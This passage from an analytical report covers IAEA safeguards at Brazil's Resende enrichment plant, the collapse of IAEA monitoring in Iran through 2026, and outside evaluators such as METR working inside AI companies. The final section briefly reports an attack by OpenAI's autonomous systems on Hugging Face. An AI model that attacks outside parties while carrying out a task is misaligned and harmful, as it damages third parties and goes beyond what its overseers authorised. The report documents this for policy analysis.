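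The IAEA has since tried to leave less to judgement. Its revised procedure, finished in 2024, uses a model of a secret plant, with standard times for processing a significant quantity of material. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and Brazil, helped define it. Analysts use it to classify each route by whether it would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer, and the IAEA puts more effort into the short routes and the most sensitive material. By mid-2025 it had applied the revised procedure to 45 states that had the broader conclusion. The IAEA found that the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few.

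## Inspecting shielded centrifuges at Resende, Brazil

Brazil's commercial uranium enrichment plant is at Resende, about 100 km from Rio de Janeiro. In 2000 the state-owned company INB signed a contract with the Brazilian navy to build the plant with centrifuges the navy had designed. When IAEA inspectors visited in early 2004, before any uranium had been put into the plant, they found panels hiding the centrifuges. Brazilian officials acknowledged this and argued that they didn't have to disclose every detail of the process, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*.

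Article 7 of the Additional Protocol allows a state to protect secrets in this way, but Brazil had not adopted the protocol. It relied on its existing safeguards agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the agency that Brazil and Argentina set up in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material. Morrison shows in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* that this agreement supported both Brazil's position and the IAEA's. It required the IAEA to preserve technological secrets and ask for only the minimum information it needed, but also to do whatever was necessary for verification. Brazil and the IAEA therefore had to work out how much of a centrifuge an inspector needs to see.

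### Which checks require a view of the machines

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas very fast. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine produces little enrichment and little product, so operators pipe many together into a cascade. Adding machines in parallel increases the quantity of product, and adding stages in series increases its enrichment. The gas enters from steel cylinders at a feed station and leaves as enriched product and depleted tails.

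Brazil declared that Resende would enrich uranium to no more than 5%. IAEA guidance for designers of enrichment plants lists three things inspectors need to detect, and each requires different evidence.

| What inspectors need to detect | Main evidence | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of declared uranium | Weights and samples from cylinders | The cylinders, almost all outside the cascade hall |
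| Extra production from undeclared feed | Unexplained pipes, cylinders, or feed and withdrawal points | The pipework, or everything that crosses the hall's boundary |
| Enrichment above the declared level | Altered pipework, radiation from the gas, gas samples, swipes | Pipes and valves, but not the inside of a centrifuge |

Inspectors can check the declared uranium with a balance like the one they used in South Africa. Suppose 1,000 kg of natural uranium goes in, containing 7.1 kg of uranium-235. If the plant makes product at 3.5% and tails at 0.3%, about 128 kg of product containing 4.5 kg of uranium-235 should come out, along with 872 kg of tails containing 2.6 kg. Very little uranium is inside the cascade at any moment, so inspectors can check nearly all of this without entering the hall.

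That balance can't detect undeclared feed. If the operator runs another 100 kg through the cascade from an unrecorded cylinder and collects the product and tails in other unrecorded cylinders, the declared figures will still add up exactly. Inspectors have to know every route into and out of the cascade, as the unmeasured waste at Tokai showed.

To make highly enriched uranium, the operator would have to rearrange the gas flow so that fewer machines ran in parallel and more stages ran in series, or pass the product through the cascade repeatedly. Either method changes the pipe connections or how gas moves through them. Inspectors can look for those changes, and can estimate the gas's enrichment by measuring its radiation through the pipe wall. They don't need to see the rotor or its bearings, the parts Brazil said were new.

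### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

According to Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, disagreements over safeguards in other countries with centrifuges, particularly over access to sensitive areas, had already held up a standard approach for more than a decade. In the early 1980s Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany tried to settle the matter with the IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community. The British, Dutch and West Germans ran a joint enrichment business but struggled to agree on a common position. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo.

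The project's solution was limited-frequency unannounced access, which allows inspectors into the cascade hall a few times a year at short notice. Inspectors compare the pipework with drawings or photographs, measure radiation, take samples at certain points and seal valves that should stay shut. In 1985 the IAEA estimated that a plant would need 4 to 12 of these visits a year, depending on how long the operator would need to rearrange the cascade and produce a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. In its example, 12 visits took only 12 of the year's 116 inspector-days.

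Short notice works because an operator can cover a sensitive part much faster than it can rebuild a cascade. Before inspectors enter, the operator has time to put away drawings and close off a workshop, but not to undo weeks of work on the pipes. Inspectors can also follow an agreed route that passes the connections they need to check and avoids the places where they would learn the most about the machines.

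The number of visits still matters. Suppose an operator needs six weeks to rearrange a cascade, make the material and restore the original layout. If inspectors choose each visit's date at random, the chance that at least one visit falls within those six weeks is

1 − (1 − 6/52)^n

where n is the number of visits a year. Twelve visits give a 77% chance and four give 39%, assuming that the inspectors recognise the change when they see it. A faster plant makes the odds worse. The IAEA's design guidance warns that some plants could produce highly enriched uranium sooner than safeguards planners once assumed, and inspectors now have additional tools, including swipe samples and instruments that measure flow and enrichment inside the pipes.

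The alternative, known as perimeter control, was to keep inspectors out of the hall and monitor everything that crossed its boundary. In 1985 the IAEA described this as "complex, costly and intrusive". Inspectors would need enough cameras, seals and instruments around the hall to be sure that no uranium could enter or leave undetected.

### What Brazil and the IAEA agreed

Brazil initially favoured something close to perimeter control. The foreign ministry said in an official note published by Agência Brasil (2004) that ABACC had already accepted Brazil's proposed procedures. ABACC's Secretary, Palacios (2004), confirmed in *Statement of ABACC at the 48th General Conference* that ABACC had designed a perimeter approach for the first two cascades that would preserve the operator's secrets. Palacios acknowledged that the IAEA still had to find the arrangement satisfactory.

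ABACC endorsed Brazil's position and prepared a detailed technical proposal for inspections. Its governing commission had an advisory group examine the proposal, and by July 2004 staff had added the group's recommendations. ABACC also bought equipment to carry it out. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004), the IAEA's negotiations with Brazil started from this proposal. However, ABACC's approval couldn't replace the IAEA's, because the IAEA has to draw its own conclusions from its own measurements.

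On 18 October Brazil announced that inspectors could see the centrifuges' pipes and valves while other components stayed behind panels. The head of its nuclear commission said the IAEA was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access", the Arms Control Association reported. Three IAEA experts visited the next day to check the plant against the design information Brazil had submitted and to judge whether the restrictions would impede their work, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). INB told the press the experts could see the sampling points, connections and pipes.

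Inspectors returned in mid-November, and on 25 November IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei announced an agreement in principle. He was confident it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial interests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

The terms are confidential, so the details come from press reports and analysts. Squassoni and Fite write in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil could apparently keep the bearings covered in the first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. Presumably the new casings would hide the bearings without extra panels. The plan also called for more seals and surveillance at key points where gas entered and left the cascades. Morrison cites a report that Brazil agreed to make the panels smaller.

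The settlement combined the two approaches from the 1980s. Inspectors could examine the pipework, as they do under the Hexapartite model, and they monitored the gas flows more closely to compensate for what they couldn't see.

### Trade secrets and unequal obligations

Brazil said its rotors floated on electromagnetic bearings and its centrifuges were 25% more efficient than existing ones. Critics replied that Urenco, the European enrichment company, had tried a similar bearing design and dropped it as inefficient. Outsiders could not test Brazil's figure because of the secrecy around the centrifuges. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil was worried about having only two hours to cover sensitive parts before an inspection, which would explain why it wanted permanent panels.

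Brazil's wish to hide the bearings was not unusual, even if they were worth less than it claimed. The IAEA had recognised in 1985 that cascade halls contain information that needs protection for commercial and non-proliferation reasons. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had admitted supplying centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so governments had good reason to limit how many people saw how such machines worked.

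Brazil also repeated its complaint about slow disarmament. Squassoni and Fite explain that when Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998, it assumed it would keep its right to develop nuclear energy and would not have to accept further safeguards. In October 2004, its foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said Brazil would delay signing an additional protocol to avoid revealing its technological advances, according to Agência Brasil's *Amorim* (2004).

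The complaint about disarmament is fair, but it doesn't show that Brazil was being singled out at Resende. West Germany, Japan and the Netherlands had no nuclear weapons either, and they had helped design a system that let inspectors into cascade halls.

### Precedent and hidden capacity

Palmer and Milhollin (2004) made the critics' case in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, published in *Science* that October. They found little evidence that Brazil intended to make bombs. They were more concerned about the precedent, since Iran was planning its own enrichment plant and could demand the same treatment under the same treaty. Brazil itself could now cite a precedent for the panels at Resende, because the IAEA had for years allowed the navy to shield centrifuges at a small pilot plant.

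Palmer and Milhollin also argued that the pilot plant was a poor guide because Resende would be so much larger. They estimated that enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 3,500 separative work units (SWU), a measure of enrichment effort. If an operator understated its plant's capacity by 5% and secretly used the difference, it would gain 1,000 SWU a year at the 20,000 SWU they gave for Resende's first cascade, less than a third of what one bomb requires. At the 200,000 SWU a year projected for 2014, it would gain 10,000 SWU, enough for nearly three bombs.

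The difference in scale is therefore a strong argument, but removing the panels would not eliminate the risk. Squassoni and Fite note that critics of the Hexapartite system complain that the IAEA doesn't verify how much each centrifuge can enrich, so operators could understate a plant's output even where inspectors can see the machines. To use hidden capacity, an operator also needs undeclared feed and somewhere to withdraw the product. The added monitoring at Resende addressed that problem more directly than a view of the bearings would have.

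According to Palmer and Milhollin, Brazil argued that it should be enough for inspectors to see everything that entered and left the plant. That would be enough only if inspectors knew they were seeing every route in and out. To know that, they needed either a view of the pipes or a secure perimeter, and the settlement gave them some of both.

Palmer and Milhollin suspected that Brazil was really hiding where its centrifuges came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted him for selling blueprints to Iraq, and there was evidence that he had helped Brazil too. Brazil insisted that its technology was entirely its own. Panels would hide a stolen design as well as an original one, so their use doesn't show who was right. A stolen design would be serious, but it wouldn't show that Brazil was misusing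 uranium.

Palmer and Milhollin also warned that a country with a large stock of uranium enriched to 3.5% could make bomb material quickly if it left the treaty, because reaching 3.5% takes more than half the work needed to reach weapon grade. This risk had little to do with the panels. Inspectors might give early warning, but they can't undo the enrichment already done.

### Two decades of inspections

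The plant began testing with uranium hexafluoride in February 2005, and Brazil formally opened it in May 2006. Peixoto's *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (2010) describes how ABACC and the IAEA share equipment and carry out unannounced inspections, both jointly and independently. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the two agencies completed joint unannounced and short-notice inspections in 2024. The report counts 80 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites in Brazil and Argentina combined, 47 of them owned by ABACC. ABACC also describes a training course in which six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA did practical work inside the enrichment unit at Resende.

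Inspectors have therefore been able to work with Brazil's secrecy for about two decades. This record is weaker evidence that they would catch a small undeclared feed of uranium, because it would look just as uneventful if the plant had hidden one.

In its design guidance for new plants, the IAEA says that an operator should consider covers such as Resende's panels only when keeping inspectors out of a particular place can't protect the secret. Because a finished plant is much harder to change, the IAEA recommends planning inspection routes and sampling points before construction, so that inspectors can reach the pipes they need to check without passing sensitive equipment.

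### Looking only where the question requires

The Resende talks made progress once the two sides moved from general rights of access to particular pipes and valves. A request to see the centrifuges is too broad because it includes the bearings, which reveal a great deal about the technology but almost nothing about where the uranium goes. If the question is whether anyone has added a pipe that could carry undeclared gas, both sides know what an inspector has to look at.

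Once the question is specific, inspectors can look for the least revealing observation that would answer it. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart et al., 1981) did this systematically for a planned American plant, narrowing 290 combinations of instrument, location and purpose to ten candidate strategies. Inspectors carrying portable detectors among the machines would need to enter every week to every month. Fixed detectors might reduce this to once every three to twelve months. Other options put detectors on the roof or behind openings in the wall, where inspectors would see very little of the machines. These were early estimates, and Gordon and colleagues warned that some of the strategies might prove impractical.

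A restricted view is useful to inspectors only if the operator can't fake it. Gordon and colleagues rejected having plant staff carry a camera for the inspectors, because staff could misrepresent its location or what it was showing. They preferred fixed cameras, whose position and field of view inspectors could verify themselves. An auditor who checks model weights without reading them will also need to make sure the check can't be faked.

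Finally, inspectors should say what they haven't verified. At Resende, looking at pipes and monitoring gas flows can support the conclusion that the plant has no undeclared feed and isn't enriching uranium above 5%. These checks can't establish the true capacity of each centrifuge, where the design came from, or whether Brazil has centrifuges somewhere else. Inspectors couldn't settle that last question at Resende even if Brazil removed every panel.

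## Iran's monitoring and its loss, 2015 to 2026

At Resende, inspectors accepted a restricted view of the centrifuges and have kept that access for two decades. In Iran they had much wider access than the standard agreement and the Additional Protocol provide, but they lost almost all of it between 2021 and 2026. The IAEA has a fairly precise figure for how much of its most sensitive uranium Iran had on 13 June 2025, but it can't say where any of that uranium is now.

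### Access under the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years and to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. The UN Security Council, in *Resolution 2231* (2015), asked the IAEA to report at any time if it had reasonable grounds for concern about Iran's compliance.

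Inspectors could enter the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow daily on request. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* puts the planned team at 130 to 150 designated inspectors. None would be American, because Iran would generally accept only inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations.

Between visits, the IAEA used online enrichment monitors attached to the pipes. A detector counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off, which shows how much of that isotope is in a section of pipe. Pressure and temperature sensors show how much gas there is altogether. So

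enrichment = uranium-235 in the pipe ÷ all uranium in the pipe

The monitor repeats this calculation continuously, whereas a gas sample must go to a laboratory and reflects only the moment it was taken.

The deal also covered the supplies that a secret enrichment plant would need. According to the May issue of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors followed the production of uranium ore concentrate and checked whether it reached the declared conversion plant. They monitored the manufacture of rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders inside centrifuges, and of bellows, the flexible joints that connect them. They also monitored stored centrifuges, which Iran could take out only to replace failed machines. Iran would therefore have needed a second, secret supply of uranium and centrifuges to equip a secret plant. This monitoring was a much better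 way to check that Iran's declarations were complete than occasional visits to suspicious buildings.

The deal set a time limit for resolving IAEA requests to visit suspicious undeclared sites. Iran and the agency had 14 days from the request to agree on a visit or another way to settle the question. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight parties had seven days to advise, and Iran then had three days to comply. The commission needed only five votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a decision the other five supported.

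Critics complained that 24 days was long enough to clear a site, but the Additional Protocol has no deadline for settling disputes over access. The delay mattered less for work with uranium, because uranium is hard to clean up completely. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from sampling Kalaye Electric, a Tehran workshop, for months and renovated it, but inspectors still found enriched uranium particles there. Computer work on a bomb, or tests that used no nuclear material, might leave nothing to find.

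*JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites* adds that no government could start an inspection without the IAEA's agreement. The agency could accept "alternative arrangements" in place of a visit.

### Who took the samples at Parchin?

An unusual arrangement of that kind, made under a separate agreement between Iran and the IAEA, was already causing controversy. It concerned Parchin, a military complex south-east of Tehran. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a building there in about 2000 for explosives tests, possibly connected with nuclear weapons. In early 2012 it asked to visit. Iran refused for more than three years, during which satellite images showed demolition, earth-moving and new asphalt around the building.

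In September 2015, Iranian staff took swipe samples inside the building under a confidential arrangement with the IAEA. An Iranian spokesman said no IAEA inspectors had been present. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's Director General, visited the building on 20 September. He said the agency had monitored the sampling and could confirm that the samples were authentic.

Critics objected that a suspect should not collect the evidence. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, said he could not think of a similar case. Amano replied that the agency had followed its established procedures.

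Samples can be useful even when the inspected party handles them. At Rokkasho, the operator's staff handle the bottles while an inspector watches. At Parchin, where Iranians held the cloths, the samples' value depends mainly on whether the IAEA chose the spots and could see without a break that the right cloth touched the right surface and went into the right bag. Outsiders can't check this because the arrangement is secret. Even with a good camera view, an inspector who isn't in the room may miss a drain or a patch of fresh paint worth sampling.

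The laboratories found two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material in the building. The chamber was no longer there. In its final assessment that December, the IAEA said that Iran's earlier work at the site had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened, and that its information did not support Iran's explanation that the building had stored chemicals.

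The sampling was a weak form of verification. If inspectors controlled every step, the samples showed what was on those surfaces in September 2015. They couldn't have shown what was there before 2012, even if inspectors had done the swiping themselves.

### How the monitoring ended

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in stages, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing the rest, including the Additional Protocol. Inspectors lost daily access to the enrichment plants and complementary access everywhere. They could still carry out routine inspections under the standard agreement.

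As a stopgap, Iran and the IAEA agreed that cameras would keep running at places inspectors could no longer visit, and that Iran would keep the recordings. Iran would hand over the recordings if the United States lifted sanctions and erase them otherwise. This could have worked, because footage preserves continuity of knowledge even if nobody watches it for a year, as long as inspectors eventually get all of it and can confirm it is unaltered.

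But someone has to maintain the cameras and replace their storage when it fills up. In a statement quoted by Crisis Group, Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, told the Board that Iran's failure to let the IAEA access the agency's equipment was "seriously compromising" its ability to maintain continuity. At Karaj, where Iran made centrifuge parts, an attack in June 2021 destroyed one of the cameras. When Iran later showed inspectors what was left, that camera's recordings were missing. By November, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, judged that inspectors had become less able to detect Iran moving nuclear assets to undeclared sites.

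In June 2022 the Board criticised Iran for not explaining the uranium particles that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing all the cameras and monitors installed under the deal. The agency never received the recordings Iran had promised.

Inspectors still had good information about the enriched uranium. They measured each cylinder of uranium enriched to 60% when the operator disconnected it from the cascades, and relied on estimates mainly for the material still inside the plant. They last visited Fordow on 10 June 2025 and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June.

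Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The attacks, which ended on 24 June, affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the agency.

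On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any nuclear material it moved out of a safeguarded facility. Moving the uranium to safety was an understandable response to an air raid, but the IAEA can't distinguish an undeclared move from diversion.

Inspections partly recovered that autumn. On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures covering all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. In his opening statement to the November Board meeting (IAEA, 2025), Grossi reported inspections at many of the undamaged sites. On 20 November the Board asked for detailed information about Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. The agreement had achieved little at the bombed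 sites. The IAEA had reported a week earlier that Iran had taken no steps to implement it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of American-Iranian talks in Geneva that Grossi had attended as an adviser. The IAEA stopped its inspections once more. When it resumed them in June, inspectors went only to the Bushehr power station.

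### Why later access can't restore the record

If the seal on a cylinder of uranium breaks, an inspector loses continuity of knowledge but can usually weigh and sample the cylinder again. A gap in monitoring centrifuge production is harder to make up for, because an inspector who returns later can count the centrifuges still in the workshop but not those that were made and moved elsewhere in the meantime.

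The September issue of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes the lost knowledge of uranium stocks as a problem that "urgently needs to be addressed", but says the agency will not be able to restore continuity of knowledge for centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate. Grossi said in November 2025 that he aimed to "restore continuity of knowledge", according to Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025). For the period that has already passed, he can at best get a new starting point and a plausible reconstruction.

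| | Last reliable knowledge | What inspectors could establish on returning | What could stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | June 2025 | How much Iran presents to them | Whether any missing uranium was lost in the attacks or hidden |
| Centrifuges | February 2021 | How many are at the places they visit | How many Iran has made since, and where the others are |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 | The stocks Iran shows them | How much Iran has produced, and whether some went to a secret plant |
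| The new Isfahan enrichment plant | None | What is there now | What was there in June 2025 |

The IAEA knows how much uranium to expect, so the uranium might look like the easiest of these to settle. The agency estimated the stock enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg, and inspectors had directly verified 432.9 kg of that. At 60%, the whole stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The unverified 8 kg contains less than a fifth of a significant quantity.

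The attacks have made that accuracy much less useful. Iran might present 399 kg and report that the other 42 kg was lost under a collapsed building. The missing 42 kg would be less than a tenth of the stock, but it would contain one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to find traces of the uranium in the rubble and estimate from them how much was lost. As at Tokai, the estimate could be too uncertain to rule out diversion.

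In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025), Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, expects inspectors to face unexploded bombs, toxic uranium compounds, and records mixed with broken concrete and steel. Even an honest Iran might struggle to account for everything, so doubts about the correctness and completeness of its declarations could persist.

Rauf notes that the IAEA has an accurate count, from just before the attacks, of tagged storage cylinders sorted by quantity and enrichment. He estimates that the 60% uranium would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across. If Iran presented all the cylinders intact, inspectors could match the tags and measure the contents, which would remove most of the uncertainty about this stock. But the 42 kg in the example would fit in two cylinders, which are easy to hide.

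The centrifuge gap is harder to close. Before the attacks, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed at its three known enrichment plants. Inspectors could count those, but since February 2021 they had not known how many others Iran was making. A small number can matter a great deal. At Fordow, one pair of cascades with up to 350 advanced centrifuges, equal to less than 2% of the number installed, was largely responsible for raising output to more than 34 kg of 60% uranium a month, about four-fifths of a significant quantity. The pair started from uranium already enriched to 20%. The same number of machines starting from natural uranium would produce much less, but the IAEA has also lost track of 184 kg of 20% uranium.

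Iran could give the agency its production records for the missing years, as South Africa did. Inspectors could compare them with purchases of carbon fibre, workers' logs and the serial numbers of surviving machines. But bombing hit several of the workshops, and for the part of the five-year gap after June 2022, there are no recordings to check the records against. If an AI developer failed for a month to record who accessed its model weights, it would leave a similar gap, even if its log for the following month were perfect.

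### Isfahan, and the position in November 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the IAEA it intended to establish a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and said inspectors could examine the design information there. The agency arranged to visit the next day but cancelled when the attacks began.

No inspector has ever seen the plant. In November 2026 the IAEA told governments that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant and did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters that they thought it was in a tunnel network at Isfahan, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reaches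 the same conclusion. The tunnels held uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Iran declared the tunnels about two decades ago as a possible store for nuclear material in case of military strikes, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025).

The IAEA would have known more if Iran had followed modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a plant. Iran stopped applying this rule in February 2021, although the IAEA maintains that it had no right to do so. Under the older rule, a state can normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The declaration of 12 June was true as far as anyone knows, but inspectors learned little more from it than the plant's name and general area.

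The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency offered to examine the design documents away from the plant, for example at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran answered that the plant and the tunnels had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". Satellite images that month showed regular vehicle traffic around a tunnel entrance. The IAEA asked to visit, since images of vehicles can't show whether anyone is moving uranium.

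By November 2026 the estimate of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium was 17 months old, although the IAEA aims to check such material every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was the only site inspected in the previous quarter. Inspectors were there from 12 to 15 September, but they learned nothing about the missing material because the plant runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%.

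The figure is often quoted as if it were current. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), for instance, says that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg. Iran may still have all of it or may have lost some in the bombing, and it could have enriched some further. Grossi has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but stressed that this doesn't mean Iran has one.

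### Could inspectors' findings guide an attack?

Iran argues that it can't safely reopen sites to inspection while the United States is threatening to bomb them again. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its essential security. In August its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said there could be no inspections of bombed sites without an approved protocol for wartime conditions, according to the Iranian state media outlet Press TV (*Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026).

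Iran also worries about who would get the information inspectors collect. In November it complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, the Associated Press reported. Iran stressed that nobody should disclose, misuse or exploit what inspectors learned. AI developers raise a similar objection to auditors who would learn how they protect their weights.

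The concern predates the attacks. In 2012 Fereydoon Abbasi, then Iran's nuclear chief, told the IAEA's General Conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He had survived an assassination attempt in 2010, and Israel killed him in June 2025.

Iran can also point to reports that the United States used weapons inspections in Iraq for spying. In the 1990s the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, searched for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes and worked alongside the IAEA. Because Iraq kept moving its secret papers and equipment, UNSCOM's inspectors began using radio scanners to listen to the security units that moved them, which also protected Saddam Hussein. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used this eavesdropping for its own intelligence. That March, The Washington Post reported that American agents had also hidden equipment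 in UNSCOM's camera network, without telling the commission, to intercept Iraqi military communications.

In December 1998, shortly before these disclosures, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included bases of the same security units. The disclosures showed that a government could use an inspection body as cover for spying on the country being inspected, though they didn't prove that the targets were chosen using inspectors' information. Inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments.

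Iran's case doesn't show that the IAEA passed secrets to the country's attackers. The agency's inspectors are international employees, and it has a duty to protect confidential information. Israel and the United States also had their own intelligence on Iran. But the IAEA's published reports did contain some useful detail. The May 2025 report listed the centrifuge types and the number of operating cascades at each plant, in some cases hall by hall. The Board released it to the public on 11 June, two days before the attack. Similar reports had been public for years, so the release date is poor evidence that this one helped anyone plan the strikes.

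Iran's concern is more persuasive for inspections after an attack, because the inspectors' report would be useful to the attackers even if nothing leaked. Inspectors at Fordow would learn what had survived, and if they verified the 60% uranium, they would know where it was. The United States is a member of the Board, which asked in a November 2025 resolution for reports on the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium.

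The IAEA answers that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran can't suspend it under any circumstances. Iran argues that the agreement has no provisions for inspections in wartime, but that gap doesn't give Iran a right to stop them altogether. Grossi has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account as far as the agreement allows, and in November 2026 the IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". Grossi has also said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities.

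In a joint statement from September, published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany acknowledged that safety concerns had affected the IAEA's work but said that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors away. Fifteen months after Iran was found in non-compliance, they also asked the Board to complete the formal step that the IAEA's Statute requires after such a finding. In November they accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

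The four governments are right about Iran's legal duty, and inspectors can work safely, which removes one practical objection. But their statement doesn't address what an attacker could do with the inspectors' findings, and one of the four had bombed the sites. Rauf also describes a deadlock. Iran reportedly wants guarantees against attack before it fully cooperates, but he argues that other governments can't credibly give them until the IAEA has accounted for Iran's material.

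Iran's objection also applies to only some of what it has withheld. Iran could report how much uranium it still has without identifying the tunnel where the uranium is stored. Most of its declared facilities were not hit in the June 2025 attacks, and inspectors visited many of them that autumn without any reported harm to Iran's security. The IAEA could also leave precise locations out of its reports to the Board, but its inspectors would still have to know them, and Iran would have to trust the agency to keep them secret.

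Neither side had changed its position by early December. On 7 December Eslami said that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran and that the country's Leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). He also said that Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged nuclear installations.

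## Outside assessors inside AI companies in 2026

In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies invited outside assessors to work inside them, and either company could end the arrangement. By contrast, a treaty obliges Iran to admit IAEA inspectors, and the agency can point to that obligation when Iran refuses them access.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to slow down. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he was under some pressure because details had just emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that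 hosts AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of its risk reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead read that information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

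EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes an arrangement in which six METR employees have workspace in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment. Their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under the arrangement, METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into those categories.

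Unlike Brazil's panels at Resende, which limited what inspectors could see, Anthropic's redaction right limits what METR can repeat after seeing the evidence. METR can still use that evidence to reach its conclusion, but everyone else has to trust METR's reading of it.

Using company equipment helps the assessor and also protects the developer, because attackers can breach an outside assessor's own systems. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near-misses. If METR's staff read Anthropic's secrets only on Anthropic's machines, an attacker who breaches METR could steal less. Nuclear inspectors accept a similar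 rule for sensitive design information. But the assessor then depends on the developer's machines to show everything relevant, much as inspectors at Rokkasho worried about sharing instruments with the operator.

### OpenAI's four agreements

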